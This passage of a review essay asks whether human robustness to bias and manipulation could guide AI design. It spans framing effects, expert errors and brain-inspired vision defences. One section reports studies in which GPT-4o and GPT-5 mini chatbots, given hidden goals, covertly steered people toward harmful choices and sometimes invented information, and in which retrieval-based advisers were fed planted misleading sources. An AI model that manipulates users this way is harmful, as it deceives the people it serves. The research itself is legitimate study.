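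A machine can't inherit a failure that people don't have, so anyone checking for inherited failures should be selective about which human biases to look for. Pilli and Nallur cite a catalogue of more than 200.

### Is changing the answer a mistake?

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the framing effect in the disease problem comes from imprecise wording. The description of the gamble covers all 600 people, but "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. A reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and might take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading, the sure option is better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so it makes sense to choose the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second.

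If that were the whole explanation, precise wording should remove the effect. *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada (Joe and Leif, 2013), tested Mandel's proposal and found the framing effect robust to precise wording. Other researchers have completed the sure option by adding that 400 people will not be saved, which tends to weaken the effect. But the completed option mentions both gains and losses, so prospect theory would also predict a weaker effect.

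Another objection is that a speaker's choice of words carries information even when the options are logically equivalent. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full a moment ago, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that it was recently full. An official who describes a programme by the lives it saves may be implicitly recommending it. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this information leakage. Experimenters assign the wording at random, so it carries no such information, but participants may still make these inferences out of a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

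This is a good defence of people's reasoning, but a weaker one of their robustness. Learning from a speaker's wording works only if the speaker is knowledgeable and honest. Someone who wants a particular answer can choose wording that suggests it, and this works better on listeners who rely more on wording.

Gerd Gigerenzer makes a broader case against calling such behaviour irrational. He argues that people rely on rules of thumb, or heuristics, that suit the environments where they normally use them. For example, someone guessing which of two foreign cities is larger can pick the one they have heard of. This often works because large cities are in the news more. An artificial problem can remove the pattern a rule relies on, which makes the rule look foolish. Gigerenzer also objects that psychologists often judge people by abstract rules of logic or probability that don't fit the task. In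 support of his view, people who learn the odds by trying the options often choose differently from people who read a description of the same odds.

Gigerenzer is probably right about many heuristics, and if so, people perform better on average than a list of biases suggests. But his case for ecological rationality has the same limit as the argument that visual illusions are good guesses. It supports the claim that people are robust in ordinary conditions, but gives no reason to expect them to resist an opponent who studies their rules. For example, choosing the familiar name works for judging which of two cities is larger, but it can also lead shoppers to buy whichever product has the largest advertising budget.

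### An adversary trained on human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built such an opponent in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Their experiments avoid the objections about wording because participants learned from the outcomes of their own choices. The method resembles the transfer attacks in vision, except that the researchers optimised against a model of human choice fitted to data from people doing the same task.

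In the first task, a participant chose between a left and a right square 100 times. A smiley face meant a reward and a sad face meant none. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would give a reward if picked. It aimed to make the participant prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game.

1. They trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on the choices of 484 people who had played without this adversary. After each choice and reward, the network updated its memory and gave a probability for the person's next choice. Training minimised

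   L(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ)

   where Θ stands for the network's parameters and πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ) is the probability it had given to the choice that person n actually made on trial t.
2. They froze this network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary could read the network's memory and earned a point whenever the network chose the target.
3. They let the adversary play 157 new people online. The network no longer made choices. It followed each person's choices and rewards, so that the adversary had an up-to-date estimate of what that person would do next.

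People chose the target 70% of the time, even though both squares had equal rewards. Players saw only the result of the square they picked, so they did not notice rewards on the other one. In simulations, the adversary tended to put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to pick that square. Some simulated players returned to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing. Against them, the adversary placed a reward on the other square immediately after each failed attempt.

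Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. This allows a rare comparison of people and a machine under much the same attack.

| Adversary trained to exploit | Player | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 70% |
| People | Network fitted to people | 76.4% |
| People | Q-learning | 55.2% |
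| Q-learning | Q-learning | 73.4% |
| Q-learning | Network fitted to people | 58.1% |

People were about as easy to steer as the algorithm when each faced its own specially trained adversary. The small difference may overstate people's robustness, because the network modeled them imperfectly and the researchers could generate unlimited Q-learning data. But the adversaries were much less effective when they swapped opponents, so people and the algorithm must have had different weaknesses. An attack designed for one could have made the other look robust. People seemed safe from adversarial images for the same reason, until researchers used better networks to design the attacks.

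The result shows that people can be steered, but not that steering harmed them. Anyone who chose the same square every time would have earned 25 rewards, whichever square it was. The participants responded sensibly to what they saw, since the target seemed to give rewards more often. Their mistake, if they made one, was to assume that the rewards did not depend on their past choices, which is safe to assume about fruit trees but not about an app that learns from its users.

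### Two further tasks

Another task tested self-control. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, which appeared on 90% of 350 trials, and hold back when they saw the other. The adversary could change only the timing of the rare shape, and it received no information about the individual participant. It spread the rare shapes through the task but placed more of them towards the end, when people made more mistakes. Bunching them together would probably have kept people alert.

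The 139 people who faced this schedule made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for an earlier group who saw the shapes in random order. That is almost a quarter more, but only about two extra errors in 350 trials. The effect is still notable because the schedule changed only the order of events, and did so in the same way for everyone.

The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and can send some to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee. The adversary had been trained on data from 232 people whose trustee had returned random amounts.

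Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary, playing the trustee, to earn as much as possible. It repaid investors generously at first to win their trust, cut repayments sharply later, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more from the 209 people it played than a trustee that repaid at random. Confidence tricksters have long used these tactics, but the adversary learned them without instruction, from a model of how investors respond.

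A second adversary's goal was to equalize both sides' total earnings. It too made large repayments early on, but then used the resulting trust to split the money more evenly, which left a smaller gap in earnings than with either of the other trustees. The same sensitivity to how others behave can therefore support cooperation or exploitation. This complicates any plan to copy human cooperativeness into a machine, because leaving out people's responsiveness to early generosity might also leave out part of what makes them cooperate.

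### Chatbots with a hidden aim

A language model can steer people without a custom-built model of their choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to talk with one of three versions of GPT-4o, all of which had information about the user's personality. One version was meant to help, another had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and the third had the same hidden goal plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

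Each participant worked through three imaginary situations, either purchases such as a fitness tracker or emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four, talked with the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

In the emotional situations, participants switched to a harmful option 42.3% of the time with the manipulative chatbot, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one. For purchases, the paper's results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, while its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%. The reported effect size matches the figures in the results section. A hidden goal was enough to make people switch more often, and adding the list of tactics made almost no difference.

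Few people seemed to notice the manipulation. Over 86% of those who talked with the basic manipulative chatbot found it helpful. Only 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive in the purchasing situations and 8.1% in the emotional ones, although the researchers had not asked about this directly.

These shifts don't all come from flaws in human reasoning. The version with the list of tactics invented information in 3.9% of its messages about purchases, and anyone who believes a convincing lie can reach a bad decision by sound reasoning. The researchers also decided which options were harmful. Their judgment is easy to accept for a product that doesn't exist but more debatable for venting to a friend. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by following bad advice.

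Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used real payments and a choice with a provably right answer. Participants first decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final balance. The other took 6 units from each payment and 3% at the end. For a payment of x, the funds therefore keep amounts proportional to

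0.91 · (x − 2) and 0.97 · (x − 6)

The first is larger if x is below about 66.7, and the second is larger above that. Since both funds track the same index, the better fund stays better however the index moves, so a participant's attitude to risk is irrelevant.

Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund. A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini raised this to 87% when instructed to promote the better fund and lowered it to 34% when instructed to promote the worse one. Telling people that the chatbot came from their bank, and that the bank might profit from their choice, made no clear difference. Human advisers with a financial incentive had a smaller effect, with 80% of participants choosing the better fund when the adviser promoted it and 49% when the adviser promoted the other.

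The chatbot misled people about as effectively as it helped them, which suggests that most participants could not tell good arguments from bad ones on this question. The comparison is hard, and following an adviser who seems competent is a reasonable heuristic if most advisers are honest. But here it made people's accuracy depend largely on the instructions given to the chatbot.

Machines can be misled in similar ways, though perhaps not as badly. *The Illusion of Choice* describes tests of AI systems that give advice based on documents they retrieve. The researchers planted misleading sources and told the system to slant its presentation of the evidence. This lowered the accuracy of people who relied on the system by up to 50 percentage points, and lowered the accuracy of AI agents making the same decisions by up to 28. Chun and Elkins (2026) ran a separate test on decisions with explicit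 rules, reported in *The Paradox of Robustness*, and found that emotional stories had almost no effect on language models. Both results count against the general claim that people are more robust than current AI, at least in decisions based on text.

### From laboratory choices to ordinary ones

These experiments are strong evidence that the weaknesses exist. Most assigned people to conditions at random, so the wording or the adviser must have caused the difference in choices. The best-known framing effects also appear in many samples, including physicians choosing between treatments, so they aren't limited to students. The experiments can't establish how often such effects change important decisions, or by how much.

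One reason is that the stakes were tiny or imaginary. The disease problem was hypothetical, and players in the two-square task earned one cent per smiley face. Under the fund experiment's payment formula, choosing the worse fund cost a participant who invested the maximum about six pence on average. People choosing a pension may think harder, although real fees are also harder to understand.

Participants also had fewer defences than people usually have. They could not sleep on the decision, ask a friend or find another adviser. They may have trusted the chatbot partly because it came with the study. Some had to talk with it for at least ten turns, whereas a suspicious customer can leave.

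Other differences probably make the laboratory results underestimate how much people can be steered in practice. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary learned from a few hundred people playing a simple game, and had to give both squares the same number of rewards. A company with millions of users can run many more tests, has no such limit, and can learn from its failures. Manipulation can also succeed without influencing most people. A fraudster who contacts a million people can profit if one in a thousand responds, and an experiment with a few hundred participants might not detect an effect that rare.

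## Errors by experts in their own field

People in framing experiments may make errors because they have never faced such choices. Professionals have years of practice, and their mistakes can kill people. If inexperience causes most human failures, those failures should largely disappear when experts work in their own field, and engineers could model brain-inspired AI on experts rather than on people in general.

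### Physicians choosing a treatment

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many of 100 patients would be alive at each point in time, and others read how many would be dead.

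| Point in time | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| One year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| Five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18% of people who read survival figures chose radiation over surgery, compared with 44% of those who read mortality figures. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients. *Puzzle*, a teaching page on statistics, reports that 84% of physicians chose surgery with the survival wording and 50% with the mortality wording. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that radiation's advantage seems bigger when it is described as cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% than as raising survival from 90% to 100%.

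Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspect an arithmetic mistake instead. Someone who reads that 10 patients die during surgery, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of the fifth may add the three cumulative numbers. That gives 108 deaths for surgery and 101 for radiation, which makes radiation look better in the long run. Readers are less likely to make this mistake with the survival figures.

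With wording close to the original, 64% of Macchi and Zulato's students chose surgery after reading survival figures and 22% after reading deaths. When they wrote the later deaths as "22 more" and "34 more", the shares were 73% and 71%. Each group had only about 45 people, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to about 20 points. In the 1982 study, more than half of those who read the deaths still chose surgery, which suggests that the wording misled fewer people there. But in a separate experiment, the original wording strongly affected medical and statistics students as well as students from other departments, so relevant training offered little protection.

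Physicians may do better on judgements they make every week. In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, intensive-care physicians and patients' relatives or other representatives estimated a patient's chance of either surviving the hospital stay or dying during it. The researchers scored the estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had received a worse forecast than one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. Senior physicians scored 0.85 when asked about survival and 0.79 when asked about death, while the representatives scored 0.69 and 0.56. This is only partial evidence against a framing effect, because AUC depends only on how people rank the patients. The score would not change if one wording made a physician more pessimistic about every patient by the same amount.

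### What radiologists miss

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Each radiologist searched five CT scans, which contained about ten nodules each. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, these 20 spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them looked straight at it.

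Psychologists call the radiologists' failure to notice the gorilla inattentional blindness. All 25 untrained people who did the same task also missed it, so expertise may have helped, but not by much. Radiologists are fast partly because they ignore things that don't look like nodules. The gorilla was medically irrelevant, and nobody had asked the radiologists to look for one.

Irrelevance can't be the whole explanation. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five radiology papers, some of which used unexpected findings that mattered for the patient, such as a large breast mass. In work by Lauren Williams and colleagues, about two-thirds of radiologists searching for lung nodules missed such a mass. When the researchers asked another group to look for a wider range of problems, only about 3% missed it. The first group knew enough to recognise the mass, but their instructions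 had directed their attention elsewhere.

Experts also miss things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original laboratory experiment, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Targets are even rarer in breast cancer screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

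In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a hospital by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half of the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. The settings also differed in other ways. For instance, no patient's care depended on the answers in the later session. But both groups read the same images, so at least some of the cancers missed in the clinic were visible.

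Missing more of the rare targets can be a sensible policy. Suppose a fraction π of images contain a target. A searcher who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should report a target only if

P(evidence | target) / P(evidence | no target) > ((1 − π) / π) · (C_FA / C_miss)

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 1 when half the images contain a target, 99 when 1% do, and about 285 when 3.5 in 1,000 do. This is the logic of the slow-motion prior in vision. But a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary second look. If it were 285 times as bad, the threshold in screening would return to 1. A habit that works when someone is looking for a lost pen may therefore be badly set for looking for tumours.

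Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, also treat the effect as a shift in the searcher's threshold. Another cause may be that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

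Airport screeners also show the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for them. But that figure comes from undercover tests in which the testers were trying to get forbidden items through, so it reflects deliberate concealment as well as rarity.

### The familiar move in chess

Chess offers a cleaner test of whether knowledge itself can keep experts from finding the best solution. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) showed strong players a position with two winning solutions and asked for the shorter one. One was a well-known five-move smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king trapped by its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. Many experts found the smothered mate and never saw the shorter win. Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a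 familiar solution keeps someone from seeing a better one.

Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess* reports that players could find the shorter win when the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Eye tracking suggests why they missed it when the smothered mate was available. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010), the same researchers found that players' eyes kept returning to features related to their first idea, even when the players believed they were looking for alternatives. Players may therefore sincerely report having checked for a better solution when they have not.

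Stronger players were less prone to the Einstellung effect. It lowered ordinary experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations below them in skill, but the best players mostly escaped it. The effect also depends on how bad the familiar move is. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All of the experts avoided the blunder, as did most of the novices. So the failure seems largely confined to positions where the habitual answer is good but not the best. It does little harm in the chess game, since the smothered mate still wins, but it would matter more to a doctor whose first diagnosis explains most of the symptoms.

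### Experts against simple formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The outcomes they forecast included academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest later review, covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They did better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, while the experts did better in eight. The usual result is therefore a modest advantage for the formula or a tie, and even a tie favours the formula because it costs almost nothing to run.

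Inconsistency explains much of the gap. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who classified patients as psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality test. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgements from the scores, then applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves.

This seems paradoxical, since the formula learned everything from the clinician. But suppose that a clinician's judgement J consists of a stable policy P plus random error. If that error is unrelated to the truth y,

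corr(J, y) = corr(P, y) · √(Var(P) / Var(J))

If a clinician's policy correlates 0.5 with the truth and random error makes up 36% of the variance in the clinician's judgements, those judgements correlate only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with the truth. A formula that captures the policy correlates 0.5. A machine trained on human judgements can therefore leave out people's random errors, but it still learns their systematic errors because those are part of the policy.

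### Parole rulings and meal breaks

Data from ordinary work avoid the artificial setting of an experiment but can be harder to interpret. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues published an analysis of 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a meal break. Many people concluded that hunger or fatigue makes judges less likely to grant parole.

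That conclusion assumes that cases came up in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard looked into how the boards worked and reported that the order was not random. A board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole at any time of day, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

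Andreas Glöckner later pointed out another problem, which doesn't depend on differences between prisoners. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes, compared with five for refusals. If a judge has six minutes left before lunch and can tell from the file roughly how long a case will need, the judge will take a short case, which will probably be a refusal, and leave the longer one until after the break. Refusals then cluster just before the break even if hunger has no effect on judgement. Glöckner's simulations showed that this kind of scheduling could produce much of the apparent effect.

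Fatigue may still play some part, but the study can't show how large a part because nobody assigned the order of cases at random. The hospital study of mammograms is more informative because Evans and colleagues chose the cases and knew which ones contained cancer.

### When experts deserve trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating flawed intuitions, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions worked well. They spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that they mostly agreed, including on two conditions for skilled intuition.

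- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next.
- The person must have had a good opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they could not explain how. Interviewers later identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock pickers do not meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect that information.

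Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he checked patients by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

On this view, formulas outperform clinicians mostly on tasks with weak cues, which people struggle to find and use consistently, so the results don't show that clinicians are incompetent. Formulas can also do better when a task is so predictable that people's errors come mainly from occasional lapses of attention. Kahneman and Klein note that the studies have not found clinicians missing strong, simple cues that a formula detected.

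Most of the other failures also fall outside the two conditions. Physicians rarely choose their own cancer treatment. A radiologist may learn about a missed tumour only years later, if ever, and gets no practice at spotting gorillas in scans. Chess is regular and gives excellent feedback, but the researchers deliberately chose a position in which a usually reliable pattern was not the best guide. The mammogram errors fit less neatly, because the conditions explain where expertise develops better than they explain lapses by people who have it. Radiologists recognised most of the cancers when cancer was common, so they had the skill but did not always use it.

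Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors are better at checking unpaid bills than at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. Machines have similar trouble with out-of-distribution inputs.

Experts could still fail gracefully if they noticed when a problem was beyond their skill. Kahneman and Klein think good experts often can, because they recognize when a situation doesn't fit any familiar pattern. However, a strong feeling of being right is a poor guide, because confidence tends to depend on how consistent the available information is, and weak, redundant information is very consistent.

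### Forecasting AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are a current example. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it.

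Benjamin Todd also describes his own mistakes. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd says AI solved one in September 2026.

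This looks like fractionated expertise. People who are good at predicting elections and wars, or at building AI, are not necessarily good at predicting AI. The environment had also changed, since progress sped up around 2024, and Todd says many of his forecasts were a compromise between the older, slower trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. If they grow exponentially at first, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks.

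Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly right, at 40% against a result of 40.7%. The median forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%), and Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills (62% against 82%). Quick feedback also seems to help, since Todd reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected both of his mistakes in late 2025.

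Experts don't always underestimate AI. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and Todd thinks his own revenue forecast may prove too high. The errors may also largely reflect a single mistake, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would have been too low on many questions at once.

### Checklists, second readers and institutions

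Many fields have safeguards against errors by individual experts. Hospitals use checklists, many screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and courts allow appeals. When these safeguards work, they catch an individual's error before it causes harm.

How much a second reader helps depends on whether the two readers miss the same things. If each misses a fraction p of cancers, and κ is their error consistency on scans that contain cancer, both miss a fraction

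q = p² + κ · p(1 − p)

If each reader misses 30% of cancers (p = 30%) and their errors are independent (κ = 0), both would miss 9%. At κ = 0.5 both would miss 19.5%, and at κ = 1 the second reader would catch nothing the first had missed. Two radiologists picked at random from the 24 in the gorilla study would have a 69% chance of both having missed the gorilla.

Studies of second opinions give mixed results. Ralf Kurvers and colleagues (2016) pooled independent diagnoses of breast and skin cancer from more than 140 doctors. Groups could outperform their best member when the members were about equally accurate, but generally not when their abilities differed widely. In the laboratory, pairing two people did not reduce misses of rare targets. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. This also produced more false alarms,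 as expected if it lowered people's threshold for reporting a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a related idea, adding images with known targets to the workload, and found that it did not detect more targets than having two people screen each image. The tendency to miss rare targets remains "particularly stubborn", according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (January 2026).

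The evidence on checklists is also uneven. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%, in eight hospitals around the world that adopted a safety checklist. But when David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that introduced surgical checklists, they found that deaths changed only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both studies compared periods before and after checklists were introduced, so other improvements could have affected the results. A plausible explanation for the different results is that a checklist does little when staff tick the boxes because they have to, without changing how they work as a team.

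Other methods try to bring out doubts that people keep to themselves. In Klein's "premortem", a team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. This is meant to work because people think of more criticisms when told that a bad outcome is certain, and because organisations tend to suppress dissent once they have committed to a plan. The method is promising, but more criticisms may not lead to better decisions.

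Institutions catch some individual errors, but how many depends on how they are set up. Some human robustness therefore belongs to groups rather than to individual brains. A hospital can be more reliable than any of its doctors because they check one another, keep records and follow rules written after earlier accidents. A machine modelled on one doctor's brain would not come with these safeguards.

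Engineers could copy the institution instead, by having several AI systems check one another. This would only work if the systems made different mistakes, and copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. People may not be reliable second readers for machines either. Kahneman and Klein say algorithms need human supervision, but they also cite evidence of automation bias, in which people become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

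## Tests of machines built to resemble the visual brain

If a feature of the brain causes human robustness (premise 2) and engineers can transfer it (premise 3), adding that feature to a network should make the network harder to fool. Several teams have tried this with vision, where neuroscientists have detailed recordings and computer scientists have standard attacks.

Other researchers have built nothing and instead compared existing models, asking whether the more brain-like ones also resist attack better.

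### A simulated visual cortex

In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues built VOneNet, which puts a simulation of the primary visual cortex (V1) in front of an ordinary convolutional network. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Training adjusts the ordinary network but leaves the simulation fixed.

The simulation starts with a bank of Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a certain width and angle in one small part of the picture. A simple Gabor filter has the form

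g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πfx + φ)

The cosine produces the stripes, and the exponential makes them fade away from the centre. σ sets the filter's size, f sets the fineness of the stripes, and φ sets their position. Rotating the filter changes the angle it responds to. Dapello and colleagues drew these settings from values that neuroscientists had measured in monkeys. They also added random noise that grows with each unit's activity, because the number of times a real V1 neuron fires varies from one viewing of the same picture to the next, with a variance about equal to the average.

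According to the roadmap for brain-inspired safety, the simulated V1 in the first tests raised accuracy on adversarially attacked ImageNet images by 37.1 percentage points for ResNet-50, a standard network, and by 18.1 points for the older AlexNet.

But Su and Kempe (2023) point out in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* that the attacks behind the favourable comparison with adversarial training used only a sixteenth of the standard budget. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with the standard budget of 8/255, using a small three-layer network behind the simulated V1. They also tried replacing the simulated V1 with a wavelet transform, a mathematical filter that separates coarse from fine detail and is not based on recordings from monkeys.

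The table gives the percentage of correct answers. PGD (projected gradient descent) follows the gradient in repeated small steps. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks, one of which does not use gradients.

| Network | Untouched images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated V1 with brain-like noise | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| Simulated V1 without noise | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Wavelets with uniform noise | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
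| Wavelets without noise | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained network | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

The simulated V1 helps a little under PGD, where a standard network gets almost nothing right. But the wavelets do about twice as well at similar accuracy on untouched images, and adversarial training does better still. Both filters also need the added noise. These results are a problem for premise 2 because they suggest that much of the benefit comes from filtering and randomness in general rather than from details of the monkey brain.

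Those details may matter more for natural distortions. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that a V1-like filter helps only if it matches real V1 closely. Both conclusions could be right, because that study used 15 common kinds of image corruption, each at five strengths, while Su and Kempe measured worst-case accuracy under attack.

### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

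AutoAttack overstates the robustness of the noisy networks. It is normally a harsher test than PGD, and the adversarially trained network scores 26.2% under AutoAttack, down from 31.5% under PGD. But the noisy networks score far higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, so AutoAttack must have missed damaging changes that PGD found for many of the pictures. The simulated V1 would rank slightly above adversarial training on AutoAttack scores alone.

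In gradient masking, a defence hides the gradient that an attack follows, so the attack fails even though an image that would fool the network still exists. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to the nearest of ten brightness levels. A very small change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change to the image can still push many pixels over a rounding boundary and fool the network. An attacker could find such a change by leaving the rounding step out of the gradient calculation, or by trying changes and checking the network's answers.

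Noise can also hide the gradient, because the network gives a different gradient each time. The attacker can run the network k times on the same picture and average the gradients, which shrinks the random part by a factor of √k. A test without this step may overestimate a noisy network's robustness.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel encountered this problem in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They tried to include seven VOneNet models in a large comparison, but left them out because AutoAttack would not run on models with altered or masked gradients. They suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated VOneNet's robustness. AutoAttack's failure to run isn't enough to establish this, and Su and Kempe's direct test is stronger evidence.

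Gradient masking also undermines a recent claim about the retina. Neighbouring cells there share electrical connections called gap junctions, which smooth out noise. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated a grid of such cells, one per pixel, and put it in front of three standard networks. The voltage V of cell i follows

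c · dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E_L) + Σⱼ g_gap(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

where Iᵢ is the input from the pixel, c the cell's capacitance, and g_L and E_L describe current leaking out of the cell. The sum pulls each cell's voltage towards those of its neighbours j, so a change to a single pixel spreads out and fades. After 300 simulated milliseconds, the network receives each cell's peak voltage.

ResNet-50 with this filter classified 47.5% of grayscale CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD attack, while networks using two simpler image-cleaning methods scored about 10%. When Yue and colleagues also trained the network on noisy images, its accuracy under PGD rose to 83.1%, close to the roughly 89% that an unprotected network gets without an attack.

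Those numbers are suspicious because the same network scored only 75.7% under a one-step attack, the method behind the panda picture. An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage, so PGD was probably following bad directions.

Yue and colleagues confirmed the problem themselves when they rewrote the filter to let gradients through and the attacks succeeded. They conclude that gap junctions probably mask the true gradient, but suggest that the visual system may use a similar defence, since the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. They seem to confuse the brain's wiring with the attacker's knowledge. An attacker needs only a good enough model of what the retina does, even if the brain has no nerve running back to it. The filter may well help against ordinary noise, but the experiment gives little reason to think it protects against a capable attacker.

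### Training networks on brain recordings

Instead of designing a brain-like part by hand, researchers can train a network to process pictures as a brain does. The network learns its usual task while a second term in its training objective rewards resemblance to the recordings:

L = L_task + λ · D(R_network, R_brain)

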